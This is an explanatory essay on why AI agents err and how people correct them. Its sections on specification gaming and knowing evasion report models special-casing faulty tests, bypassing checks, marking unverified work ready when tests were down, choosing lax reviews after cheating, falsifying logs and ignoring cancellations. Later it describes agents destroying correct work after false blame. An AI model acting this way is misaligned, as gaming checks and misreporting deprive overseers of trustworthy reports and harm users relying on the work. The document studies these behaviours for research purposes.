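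The theory in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not cover errors caused by context missing from the prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobiles. If the model was confident in that answer, rewarding it for admitting uncertainty would not have helped. The theory is therefore a better explanation for an agent inventing figures for unreadable bills than for one summarising the tenants' break rights when the lawyer wanted the landlords'.

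### Rewarding a stand-in for the task

The idea of specification gaming predates today's language models. By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples, many from agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

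The problem remains when people do the judging. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person giving feedback think it was holding the object.

Krakovna and colleagues blame how the task was specified, not the learning method, which found a way to earn the reward as written. The Lego reward would also have needed to require that the block be the right way up and aligned with the blue one, and a designer can easily forget such a condition. A more capable agent can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, so a mistake in the reward can matter more as agents improve.

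Developers of language models use similar stand-ins. A coding model may be rewarded for passing automatic tests, and a chat model for scoring well with a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. If so, guessing is a case of specification gaming, because apparent confidence is rewarded as a stand-in for accuracy.

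In 2026, researchers tested how much the reward matters while a model is working. In a task in the style of ImpossibleBench, they asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the program to reject 7. The model could read the script that recorded its reward. In one version, the reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. In another, it was the share of tests passed, so a correct program earned 5/6.

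The model wrote a special case for the faulty test more often when the reward was all or nothing, even if the instructions prohibited special cases. Giving the model an honest alternative made special-casing much rarer. It fell from 12.2% of runs to 0.4% when the model had a tool for asking the user a question, and to 0.04% when the model could correct the tests.

These results show that the reward influences the model's choice, as specification gaming predicts. They do not show that rewards in training created the tendency, because the researchers did not train a model with different rewards. The low rates of cheating when models had an honest way out also suggest that tests without one exaggerate how often a model would cheat at work.

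### The pull of the familiar

A model may also answer a similar, more common question instead of the one the user asked. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this could happen with "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The two weigh the same, but lead is the heavier material in most comparisons in ordinary text. They use this example to illustrate what happens when a question differs from the training data, and do not test it.

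Several failures in professional tasks fit this explanation. Trehan and Chopra's research agent replaced an unusual training method with a common one, and a GPT-4o agent treated the non-existent column "Company eye" as "Company". But the first agent may have chosen the common method because it was quicker, and the second may have taken the column name for a mistake.

To test whether models switch to a different task because it is familiar or because it is easier, a researcher needs an unusual request that is no harder than the common one. For example, the lawyer could ask for a list of the leases that have no break clause. If the model returned the usual table of break clauses, it would have done more work than she asked for, so a preference for easy work could not explain the mistake. A researcher could write many pairs of common and unusual requests and count how often models give the familiar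 answer to the unusual one. Without such a comparison, familiarity is a plausible explanation supported only by anecdotes.

Kalai and colleagues consider the same explanation for another error, miscounting the letters in a word, and find it less convincing. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly, which suggests that the model that miscounted lacked a suitable method. A similar check could help when a model mistakes a request for a more familiar one. If the model answers correctly after restating the request, it was able to understand it.

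### Giving up on long work

If difficulty drives models to cheat, a harder task should produce more cheating. Researchers tested this in another 2026 experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open coding model. The model had to write a script that blocks any change to a project containing type errors, which are places where a program handles the wrong kind of data, then fix the existing errors and save its work. They varied only the number of errors and ran the task 100 times for each number.

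| Type errors to fix | Finished honestly | Saved the work by getting round the check | Quit without saving | Quit without trying to fix any errors | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

Cheating did not detectably increase with the number of errors, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 points. The model did give up much earlier when there were more errors. With 10 errors, almost every run that quit had first tried to repair something, but with 258 errors, 93% of the runs that quit had not.

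The result looks different to someone who sees only the saved work. With 10 errors, 25 of the 40 saved versions bypassed the check, and with 51 or 258 errors all of them did. Cheating had not become more common overall, but at the two higher error counts no honest versions remained in the saved work.

The model sometimes quit without presenting it as failure. In one run with 258 errors, it wrote the script, saw it block the work and reported that the script was working as intended. The instructions also told it to fix the errors, but it treated writing the script as the whole job. It did mention the remaining errors, so the substitution was not entirely silent.

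The researchers then told the model how it would be graded on the version with 258 errors. When they said only a complete solution would earn credit, it started a repair in 1 of 100 runs. When they promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, it started a repair in 41 of 100. Cheating stayed at 12 runs in both cases. No run fixed all 258 errors, but this is weak evidence about what partial credit can achieve, because that many repairs would not have fitted within the 100 steps the researchers allowed.

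The automatic count of remaining errors could also mislead. One run appeared to have fixed all but one of the 258 errors, but its last edit had put a syntax error in a file, which usually stops a type checker before it reports anything else. The model acknowledged that other errors remained.

The researchers think the number of errors triggers a kind of reflex, because the model never estimated how long the repairs would take. This is a guess, since the model writes no reasoning before it acts. They tested only one fairly small model, so a frontier model might persist longer.

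### Honest misreading or knowing evasion?

A misunderstanding and a deliberate shortcut can produce identical work. Researchers can try to tell them apart by changing something that would affect only a deliberate shortcut, such as whether anyone will check the work. The group that ran the prime-number experiment did this with several models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro.

In the study's most realistic task, the agent had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It was to mark the work as ready for release if it succeeded and undo its changes if it failed. The automatic test of speed and appearance was out of service, as stated in the project notes.

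In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek met the time limit by changing how the charts looked, recognised that the automatic checks would not catch this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers reran one of these runs many times from a point shortly before the decision. The cheating stopped when they added a message that the test was working again. A message that the test was still out of service had little or no effect, so being reminded of the test does not by itself explain the change.

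The first message could also have corrected a misunderstanding by confirming that appearance mattered. But the model's written reasoning had already noted that requirement several times, and the model had twice undone changes that broke it, so knowing evasion better explains this run. The researchers claim only that beliefs about checking can cause the behaviour, not that such beliefs explain most of it. When they removed the sentence noting that nothing enforced the requirement, cheating fell from 65% to 52% of continuations, a difference that could be due to chance.

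The same model behaved differently when its timings were unreliable. In one run, the measured times varied between about 165 and 800 milliseconds and never fell below 150. The model added a measured 129 milliseconds for one part to a guess of 20 for the rest, got 149, and decided that it had succeeded. The researchers repeated the experiment from a point before this kind of decision, and a message that the test was working again did not discourage the model from marking the work as ready. It did so in 73 of 96 continuations without the message and 55 of 57 with it, reasoning that the test would settle the matter.

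The researchers call this self-delusion, because the calculation conveniently produced the result the model needed. A model trying to escape detection would have become more careful. It is not quite an honest misreading either, since the model understood the target but misjudged whether it had met it. In 38 of 100 continuations, the model also told readers that a figure came from the official timing script when it did not.

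For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the evidence of knowing evasion is stronger. On a version of the type-error task, its reasoning described a way round the check as possible cheating and considered what a grader would look at. The researchers also let it choose how a reviewer would examine its work. After taking such a shortcut, it almost always chose the review that would not run its script, whereas after honest work it always chose the more thorough review. When they asked whether the task was complete and correct, its reasoning mentioned a problem in 92% of cases, but its reply mentioned one in only 33%.

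Gemini 3.5 Flash often read a file outside a folder after the user had told it not to look there. Gemini and DeepSeek kept working on the charts after a message had cancelled the task, and DeepSeek and Kimi K2.7 Code kept changes they had been told to undo. The researchers conclude that misguided obedience cannot fully explain these models' behaviour, and they suggest a drive to finish or explore. This conclusion is less secure than the one about checking, because an agent could also keep going if it gave too much weight to the original request.

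A model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives. In five tests, some covering 20 models, models wrote misleading final reports with no plan to mislead in their reasoning, which often showed only an intention to summarise the work. DeepSeek sometimes wrote that it wanted to pass, but removing such sentences reduced cheating by only about 5 points on average, and the true effect could be zero. A firm that finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the agent honestly misunderstood.

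When a model never had the information it needed, the best explanation is still that it misread the task by mistake. This applies to most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread and to the AM-Bench runs with missing constraints.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

Most of these explanations can be true together. Guessing can be a form of specification gaming, as the argument about reward models shows, and reading an unusual request as a common one is a kind of honest misreading. A model can also give up because the task is long, then describe its partial result as complete because confident reports earned rewards in training. A single decision can't be both a misreading and a knowing evasion, but the same model can do each on different occasions.

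In a comparison of 20 models, those that invented instructions for a fictional computer program also tended to cheat on the prime-number task, which hints that guessing and cheating share a cause. The researchers warn that this pattern came from the most extreme models and largely disappeared among the rest. It may only mean that some developers work harder on both problems than others.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence so far |
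|---|---|---|
| An answer earns more than an admission | Give credit for admitting a gap, in training as well as in tests | Frontier models declined more when told the stakes, but not enough; small models barely responded to the stakes |
| Training rewarded a stand-in | Check what the user cares about, and give the agent an honest way out | Restoring the test stopped cheating in repeats of one DeepSeek run; a tool for asking questions almost ended special-casing |
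| The pull of the familiar | State what is unusual, and have the model restate the request before it starts | Only anecdotes about the cause, so the benefit is unknown |
| Giving up | Split the work into parts and give credit for each | Many more attempts from one model, but no finished work |
| Honest misreading | Supply the missing context, or let the model ask | In LHAW, answers from a simulated user restored much of the lost performance |

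The last remedy works only if the model asks, which methods such as CLEAT try to teach.

A fix for the wrong cause can waste effort or make the problem worse. If the lawyer's model misunderstood which leases she meant, warning it that she will check its work doesn't clarify which ones. If the model tends to produce work that looks complete even when it isn't, a check that only counts rows may lead it to invent nine entries for the scans.

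GPT-OSS-120B did something similar in a game where it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. When the researchers told it that a grader would review its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before, and in 26 of the 45 runs where it cheated, it also put false entries in the log. When they told it that a grader would review every command it ran, it cheated much less often.

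## How much correcting do people do, and does it last?

Whatever causes a bad result, the user usually has to point it out. The property lawyer who finds thirty-one rows for forty leases has to tell the model, and she would rather not repeat the correction for the next portfolio. Programmers provide the best record of how often people make these corrections, because their tools can log entire conversations.

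### What the coding logs contain

The developers in SWE-chat had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves each conversation with a coding agent and links it to the code the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues collected the logs from more than 700 public repositories, with about 229,000 messages from 589 users. A language model then read each message, together with the conversation before it, and put it into one of four groups:

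- A **correction** supplies missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes the direction of the work ("you changed the wrong file").
- A **rejection** refuses or reverses the work without saying what should replace it ("undo that").
- A **failure report** tells the agent that its result does not work ("the tests are failing").
- Any other message moves the session forward, for example with a new task or a question.

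Baumann and colleagues call corrections, rejections and failure reports "pushback". In sessions with Claude Code, which make up about 69% of the data, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. These rates were similar whether the agent wrote none of the final code or nearly all of it.

In one failure report, the agent had announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still not working. In another session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting although the user corrected it several times. Agents' requests for permission to carry out a plan make up only 0.1% of their actions but were the last action before 14.7% of interruptions, so many users stepped in before the agent had changed any code.

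The 45.7% figure is approximate. Baumann and colleagues compared the model's labels with 100 that people had agreed on, and the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. The total would still be about right if the mistakes were balanced, but if they all went in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. The model was also instructed to favour pushback in unclear cases where the message contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

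Users sometimes correct an agent because they have changed their mind, not because it made a mistake, as in "On second thought, skip the tests." Large changes of mind were fairly rare, with users redirecting the whole goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Smaller ones could still account for some of the corrections.

Most sessions also ended reasonably well. A model rated each session out of 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. This probably overstates how well the agents did, because Entire.io publishes a log only when the developer keeps some of the work, so the data excludes completely abandoned sessions. The users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

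### Counting corrections by their wording

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied about 16,000 sessions to build realistic simulated users. Half came from an assistant the researchers run and a quarter from recordings of people using computers. The other quarter came from SWE-chat, so the results are not independent of Baumann's. About three quarters of the sessions had more than one user message, and 38.7% of those contained an explicit correction.

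The two figures are hard to reconcile. If a user had a 46% chance of pushing back in each of nine follow-up messages, more than 99% of such sessions would contain some pushback. Pushback probably clusters in certain sessions, and many of Lv's sessions had nothing to do with code. The counting methods also differ. Lv and colleagues searched follow-up messages for terms such as "wrong", "error", "fix", "try again" and "you missed", then used further lists to identify what the user was complaining about.

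| Complaint | Words that identify it | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | "forgot", "earlier", "previous", "as I said", "context", "again" | about 7,000 |
| Wrong approach | "wrong approach", "not this way", "should use", "instead" | about 2,100 |
| Wrong format | "format", "json", "table", "markdown", "schema" | about 1,900 |
| Ignored instruction | "ignore", "didn't follow", "as requested", "I asked" | 714 |
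| Invented content | "made up", "not real", "source?" and similar | 316 |

This method can count messages that are not corrections. For example, "Now fix the login page" contains "fix" but may be a new task. The count for lost context is especially doubtful because "try again" is on the list of corrections and "again" is on the list for lost context. A user who writes only "try again" would therefore count as complaining that the agent had forgotten something. The researchers also report corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, which should be impossible because their rule covers only messages after the first.

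The method also misses corrections that contain none of the words used to identify them, such as "The folder contains forty leases and the table covers thirty-one". A user who spots an invented date is more likely to write "that date is wrong" than "you made that up", so the figure of 316 for invented content is probably far too low. Many users will not spot the invention at all. The ranking in the table therefore shows which complaints people phrase in recognisable ways, and only roughly how often each problem occurs.

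Corrections are much rarer in ordinary chat. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 4%. Many of the others were probably short exchanges that gave the user little reason to correct anything. But as with the silent mismatches in Potts and Sudhof's data, some users will have received a wrong answer and either not noticed or not bothered to reply.

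### What people say about correcting models

Interviews give better evidence than word counts about why people correct models and when they give up. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used chatbots for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience using them for such tasks.

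Ten of the 16 named loss of context as a problem, making it the most common one. One said that giving the model the right context could take hours, and that the alternative was to start a new conversation. This supports Lv's finding that lost context is the most common complaint, although both studies have obvious weaknesses.

The interviewees usually started by repeating or rephrasing the request. Some broke the task into smaller pieces or added detail, and others started a new conversation, switched to another model or finished the work themselves. One gave up if the model got basic things wrong more than twice. Another described a model that apologised and then repeated the same answer. Several of the inexperienced users said they hadn't known they could give feedback.

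Participants' corrections were often too vague to help, such as "Improve the flow". One person found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, and another knew what they wanted but could not phrase it in a way the model understood. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues gave 20 people a version of the chat interface with six aids for giving feedback. They gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. Poor corrections are therefore partly due to the software.

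*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed eight master's students in Paris for seven months while they did internships, consulting or research. The evidence includes about 600 conversations with language models and 30 hours of group discussion. The students were starting their careers and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the study provides little evidence about senior professionals or current systems.

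Two of them, Alice and Camille, were legal interns. Alice found that the model couldn't handle a legal question that felt like one task to her, so she had to divide it into steps. Giving the whole picture at the start did not help, because the model then tried to do everything at once. Camille found that the model had trouble building on earlier versions of a piece of work and taking in her feedback. Constance, an economics student, began using many separate chats because putting too much material in one prompt led to vaguer answers.

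Splitting up the work makes each request easier, but a correction in one chat may not carry over to the next. Camille said an intern would revise an email several times without being asked, whereas she constantly had to remind the model of its instructions. The group agreed that the model's mistakes bothered them less than its failure to learn from them.

### Remembering a correction and obeying it

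An agent may repeat a mistake because it no longer has the correction, or because it has the correction but does not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent breaks a rule in its context. They used two months of one person's conversations with coding agents, in which the user had corrected the agents 142 times. They turned 19 of these corrections into test tasks whose requests did not mention the user's preferences, and wrote 29 checks for things such as cleaning up files and following the user's preferred workflow. From the other 123 corrections, they built several kinds of record and gave these to six models in different forms.

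| What the agent received | Share of preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories found by Mem0, a program that stores and retrieves information from past conversations | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, as ordinary text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as ordinary text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with stated conditions and a check on the result | 70.1% |

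Agents given the full list of rules still broke 45% of those that applied. Shortening the list to the relevant rules did not help, so its length was probably not the main problem. Sometimes the agent repeated a rule in its plan and then failed to follow it. At other times it recognised the rule but treated it as less important than finishing the task. These figures come from one user and 29 checks, so the percentages could differ a good deal for other people.

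### Turning corrections into rules

The TellOnce system tries to close this gap without retraining the model. Suppose the lawyer tells an agent, "List any lease you can't read, don't just leave it out." The system would handle her message as follows:

1. It decides whether the message contains a lasting requirement, using the recent conversation to work out what she means. It does not save instructions that apply only to the current task.
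2. It records what she wants, where the rule applies and any exceptions. This rule might apply to every lease summary, or only to work for one client. If the scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive.
3. It compares the new rule with those it already has, and adds, merges or replaces rules as needed. It deletes an old requirement only if she explicitly withdraws it.
4. It prepares a check if it can. A short program can test a simple rule that always applies, while a language model judges rules that need interpretation. The system tries each check on invented examples before using it. If no check proves reliable, the agent still sees the rule as guidance.
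5. In later tasks, it selects the rules that apply and checks the agent's actions, files and replies against them. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to a limit. Her current instructions override any saved rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks, ClawArena and the travel-planning tasks in MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The table shows the share of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest competitor on this measure.

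| Model | Benchmark | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
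| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Much of the improvement came from writing the corrections as clear rules. Checking cut the violation rate by another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena but added little on MemoryArena. The 3-point advantage over PGMem for GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena could be chance, because results varied more than that between simulated users. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method, so following the rules did little harm to the rest of the agents' work. Even in the best ClawArena result, more than a third of answers contained a violation.

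The researchers also tested feedback on the quality of the work rather than on personal preferences. With feedback saved from 60 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at new tasks scored 38.6 on average, compared with 37.0 without it. Luna's gain was similar. Advice about one bug is seldom useful for the next, whereas a preference such as "clean up temporary files" applies to almost any project.

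These results depend on simulated users, which are easier to learn from than people. Each had a fixed list of preferences and could compare every reply with it, whereas real users overlook mistakes, change their minds and give vague instructions such as "Improve the flow". Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation with one real user's correction history, but they acknowledge that it cannot capture the variety of long-term use. They tested how the system updates its rules mainly in small controlled experiments, not with users whose preferences kept changing. The extra learning and checking also require more computing, and the comparison did not equalise the amount of computing used.

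### When the correction is wrong

An agent that accepts every correction can ruin good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which a later message wrongly blamed the agent's work for a problem. In some tasks, the agent had taken over correct work with records that explained it, and in others it had just completed the work itself. The researchers scored a run only if the work was correct before the accusation.

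The agent could not settle the matter from its files. They contained the reasons for the existing work, but the facts that would disprove the accusation were in an outside system. The accusation also did not specify what to change, so any damage was the agent's own choice. The best response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, a senior engineer blames an approved security certificate for a fault on a website. There is no replacement certificate, and removing the current one would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both facts and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to investigate. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 connections to the site, all of which worked with the certificate in place and failed without it.

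The table shows seven of the models, all running in Claude Code. A language model judged whether the agent had accepted at least part of the blame, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 85.0% of the runs the experts checked.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
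| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Claude Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame. In 59% of the runs where it damaged the work, it had already cited the evidence supporting that work before changing it. Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, usually accepted the blame and then acted on it. A user who reads only the agent's messages would therefore find Opus 5's mistakes harder to notice.

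Agents were less likely to defend work they had just finished than work that came with saved records. They cited the evidence less for just-finished work, but did not damage it more often overall. Accusations were especially effective when they appeared in the project's own instructions or came from someone in authority. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, so the software around the model also mattered.

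Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses. Without safeguards, the agents damaged the work in 41.9% of runs.

- A written rule required new evidence that the agent could check before it reversed or deleted verified work. Damage fell to 13.2%.
- A block on irreversible actions held them until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 11.9%.
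- A version of the block that came into force only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence reduced damage to 10.8%.

The written rule did the most to stop agents from accepting the blame, and the blocks did more to prevent damage once they had accepted it.

Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would never damage any work. The researchers suggest adding justified accusations. Until someone does, it is unclear how often the safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real mistake. The tasks are also designed to tempt agents into doing damage, so the rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

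### What a good response requires

The right response depends on what kind of correction it is. If the user is stating a preference, the agent needs no proof, because the choice is theirs. If the user claims that something is faulty, the agent should check the claim before it changes anything. The lawyer's messages could call for quite different responses:

| What she writes | What the agent can establish | Good response |
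|---|---|---|
| "The folder has forty leases and your table covers thirty-one." | It can count the files and see that she is right | Add the nine missing leases, marked as unreadable, and ask for better copies |
| "Put the landlords' rights in a separate table." | There is nothing to check | Make the change, and ask whether she wants it in future summaries too |
| "The surveyor says the bakery's break date is wrong." | The lease supports the date, but a later deed might have changed it | Keep the date, quote the clause and ask for the deed |
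| "This isn't right. Redo it." | It cannot tell which part she means | Ask which part is wrong before changing any of it |

Asking for the deed takes the lawyer a few minutes, but if the agent replaces the correct date because the surveyor sounded certain, her client could miss the real one. When the agent changes something, it should keep the previous version and tell her exactly what is different, so that she can undo a mistaken correction.

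## Do better models remove the need for checking?

A user can correct a model only after noticing a mistake, and looking for mistakes takes time. If the property lawyer has to reread all forty leases to check a table of break clauses, she saves little time by asking a model to write it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but whether she can check less depends on how easily she would spot the remaining ones and how much a missed one would harm her client.

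### How much time does checking leave?

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, comes with a formula for this. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result is not good enough. The formula has four terms:

- *H* is the time she would need to do the task alone, 404 minutes on average.
- *R* is the time she needs to review the model's work, 109 minutes on average.
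- *M* is the time the model takes, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- *w* is the model's win rate, 0.39 for GPT-5.

If she tries the model once, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The professional always waits for the model, reviews its work, and redoes the task whenever the model's version loses. With GPT-5, waiting takes 4.5 minutes, reviewing takes 109, and redoing the task takes 404 but is needed only 61% of the time. The total averages about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Without reviewing or redoing the work, using GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast.

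She could also keep asking until the model produces good work. She needs a second attempt with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on, so the expected time is

(*M* + *R*) × (1 + (1 − *w*) + (1 − *w*)² + …) = (*M* + *R*) / *w*

With GPT-5 this is 113.5 / 0.39, or about 291 minutes, 1.39 times as fast as the expert alone.

Both methods break even at the same win rate. One try saves time only if *w* × *H*, the time it spares her on average, is more than *M* + *R*, so *w* must be above 113.5 / 404, or about 0.28. Below that rate, each retry takes more time than it saves.

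| Model | Win rate | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speed of 1 means as fast as the expert working alone. The cost savings are slightly larger, at 1.18 times for one try with GPT-5 and 1.63 times for unlimited tries.

### What the formula leaves out

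Some of the omissions make the model look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals' work also needs review and can be bad, which the formula ignores. An expert who tries again would normally tell the model what went wrong, which should improve the second attempt, and she would review that attempt faster.

Other omissions favour the model. The formula includes no cost for a catastrophic mistake, as the researchers acknowledge. It also combines an average win rate with an average task length, which overstates the time saved because models won less often on longer tasks. Suppose a model wins 60% of two-hour tasks and 20% of twelve-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. The averages, 40% and seven hours, give a saving of 2.8 hours per task, but the true saving is 1.8 hours.

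Another weakness of the calculation for unlimited tries is that it gives every attempt the same chance of success. A model might win 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average would still be 39%, but on the second half she could retry forever without a win. Repeated failure is likely when the request lacks a fact the model cannot find, since sending the same request again does not supply it.

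The 109-minute figure comes from graders who could compare the model's version with a professional's. A reviewer at work usually has only the model's version, so she has less to read but may find it harder to notice what is missing.

### Later win rates

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the best GDPval score OpenAI had published was for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. The *w* in the formula probably includes ties, because CoinGeek, a news site, gives GPT-5's combined win and draw rate as 38.8%, almost exactly the figure in OpenAI's cost table. The table below therefore uses 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro. It uses GPT-5's running time and the same review time in every row, so the later rows are rough estimates.

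| Win rate | Minutes per task, one try | Speed compared with the expert alone | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 219 | 1.85 | 50% |
| 90% | 154 | 2.6 | 71% |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 | 96% |

Even a model that never lost would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if she still reviewed everything. At a 74% win rate, halving the review time would save as much as raising the win rate to 87.5%. The lawyer might therefore gain as much from a table that gives the page and wording of each break clause as from a better model. Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up a growing share of people's working time.

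GDPval's prompts are fully specified, so these win rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain cannot go into the formula without the score itself.

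### How bad are the failures?

The formula treats any work that loses to a professional's as useless, which is too strict. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the cases that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the professional's was better. In about 23% of the ratings, the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29%, the expert called the work bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ratings, roughly 3% of the total, were for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

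These are shares of GPT-5's losses. Since it lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of its work was bad or catastrophic, including a little under 2% that was catastrophic. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, making the expert 2.2 times as fast as when working alone. A firm that can accept slightly worse work therefore gains much more from the model than OpenAI estimated, provided it can tell which work is bad.

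### What happens when a reviewer misses a failure

The formula also assumes that the expert notices every failure. Let *m* be the share that she misses. She then redoes only the failures she catches, and the expected time becomes

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *m*) × *H*

A careless review therefore makes the model look more productive. The last column shows what the saved time conceals.

| Win rate | Failures she misses | Minutes per task | Tasks delivered with an unnoticed failure |
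|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | None | 360 | 0% |
| 39% | 20% | 311 | 12.2% |
| 74% | 20% | 198 | 5.2% |
| 74% | 50% | 166 | 13.0% |

If she still misses a fifth of the failures, the better model more than halves the bad work that reaches her client. If the better model's failures are harder to spot and she misses half of them, the client receives slightly more bad work than before. The client receives the same amount as before if she misses about 47%.

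Whether she should review at all depends on *D*, the average cost of letting a failure through, measured in minutes of work. Reviewing saves time overall if

(1 − *w*) × (1 − *m*) × (*D* − *H*) > *R*

because each failure she catches costs her *H* to redo but spares her *D*. If she misses a fifth of the failures, reviewing is worthwhile when the average failure would cost more than about 10.5 hours at a 39% win rate, 15.5 hours at 74%, and 52 hours at 95%. Better models do make it reasonable to skip some reviews, starting with the work where mistakes are cheap.

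Rare disasters can account for most of that average. If 97% of failures cause a loss worth one hour of work and 3% cause a loss worth a thousand hours, the average loss is about 31 hours. That justifies a review at a 74% win rate, even though almost every failure is trivial. In the lawyer's case, a client who buys the shops without knowing that the largest tenant can leave next year might lose far more than 52 hours' worth of fees.

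### Do the remaining mistakes get easier to spot?

A benchmark of office work suggests that better models still make mistakes that are slow to find and easy to miss. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced this benchmark in June. Experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy wrote its four imaginary projects, each lasting several weeks. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 25,000 chat messages and 3,500 emails, some of which contradict one another. A model has to find the requirements scattered through these files and produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

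Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. The best models overall passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

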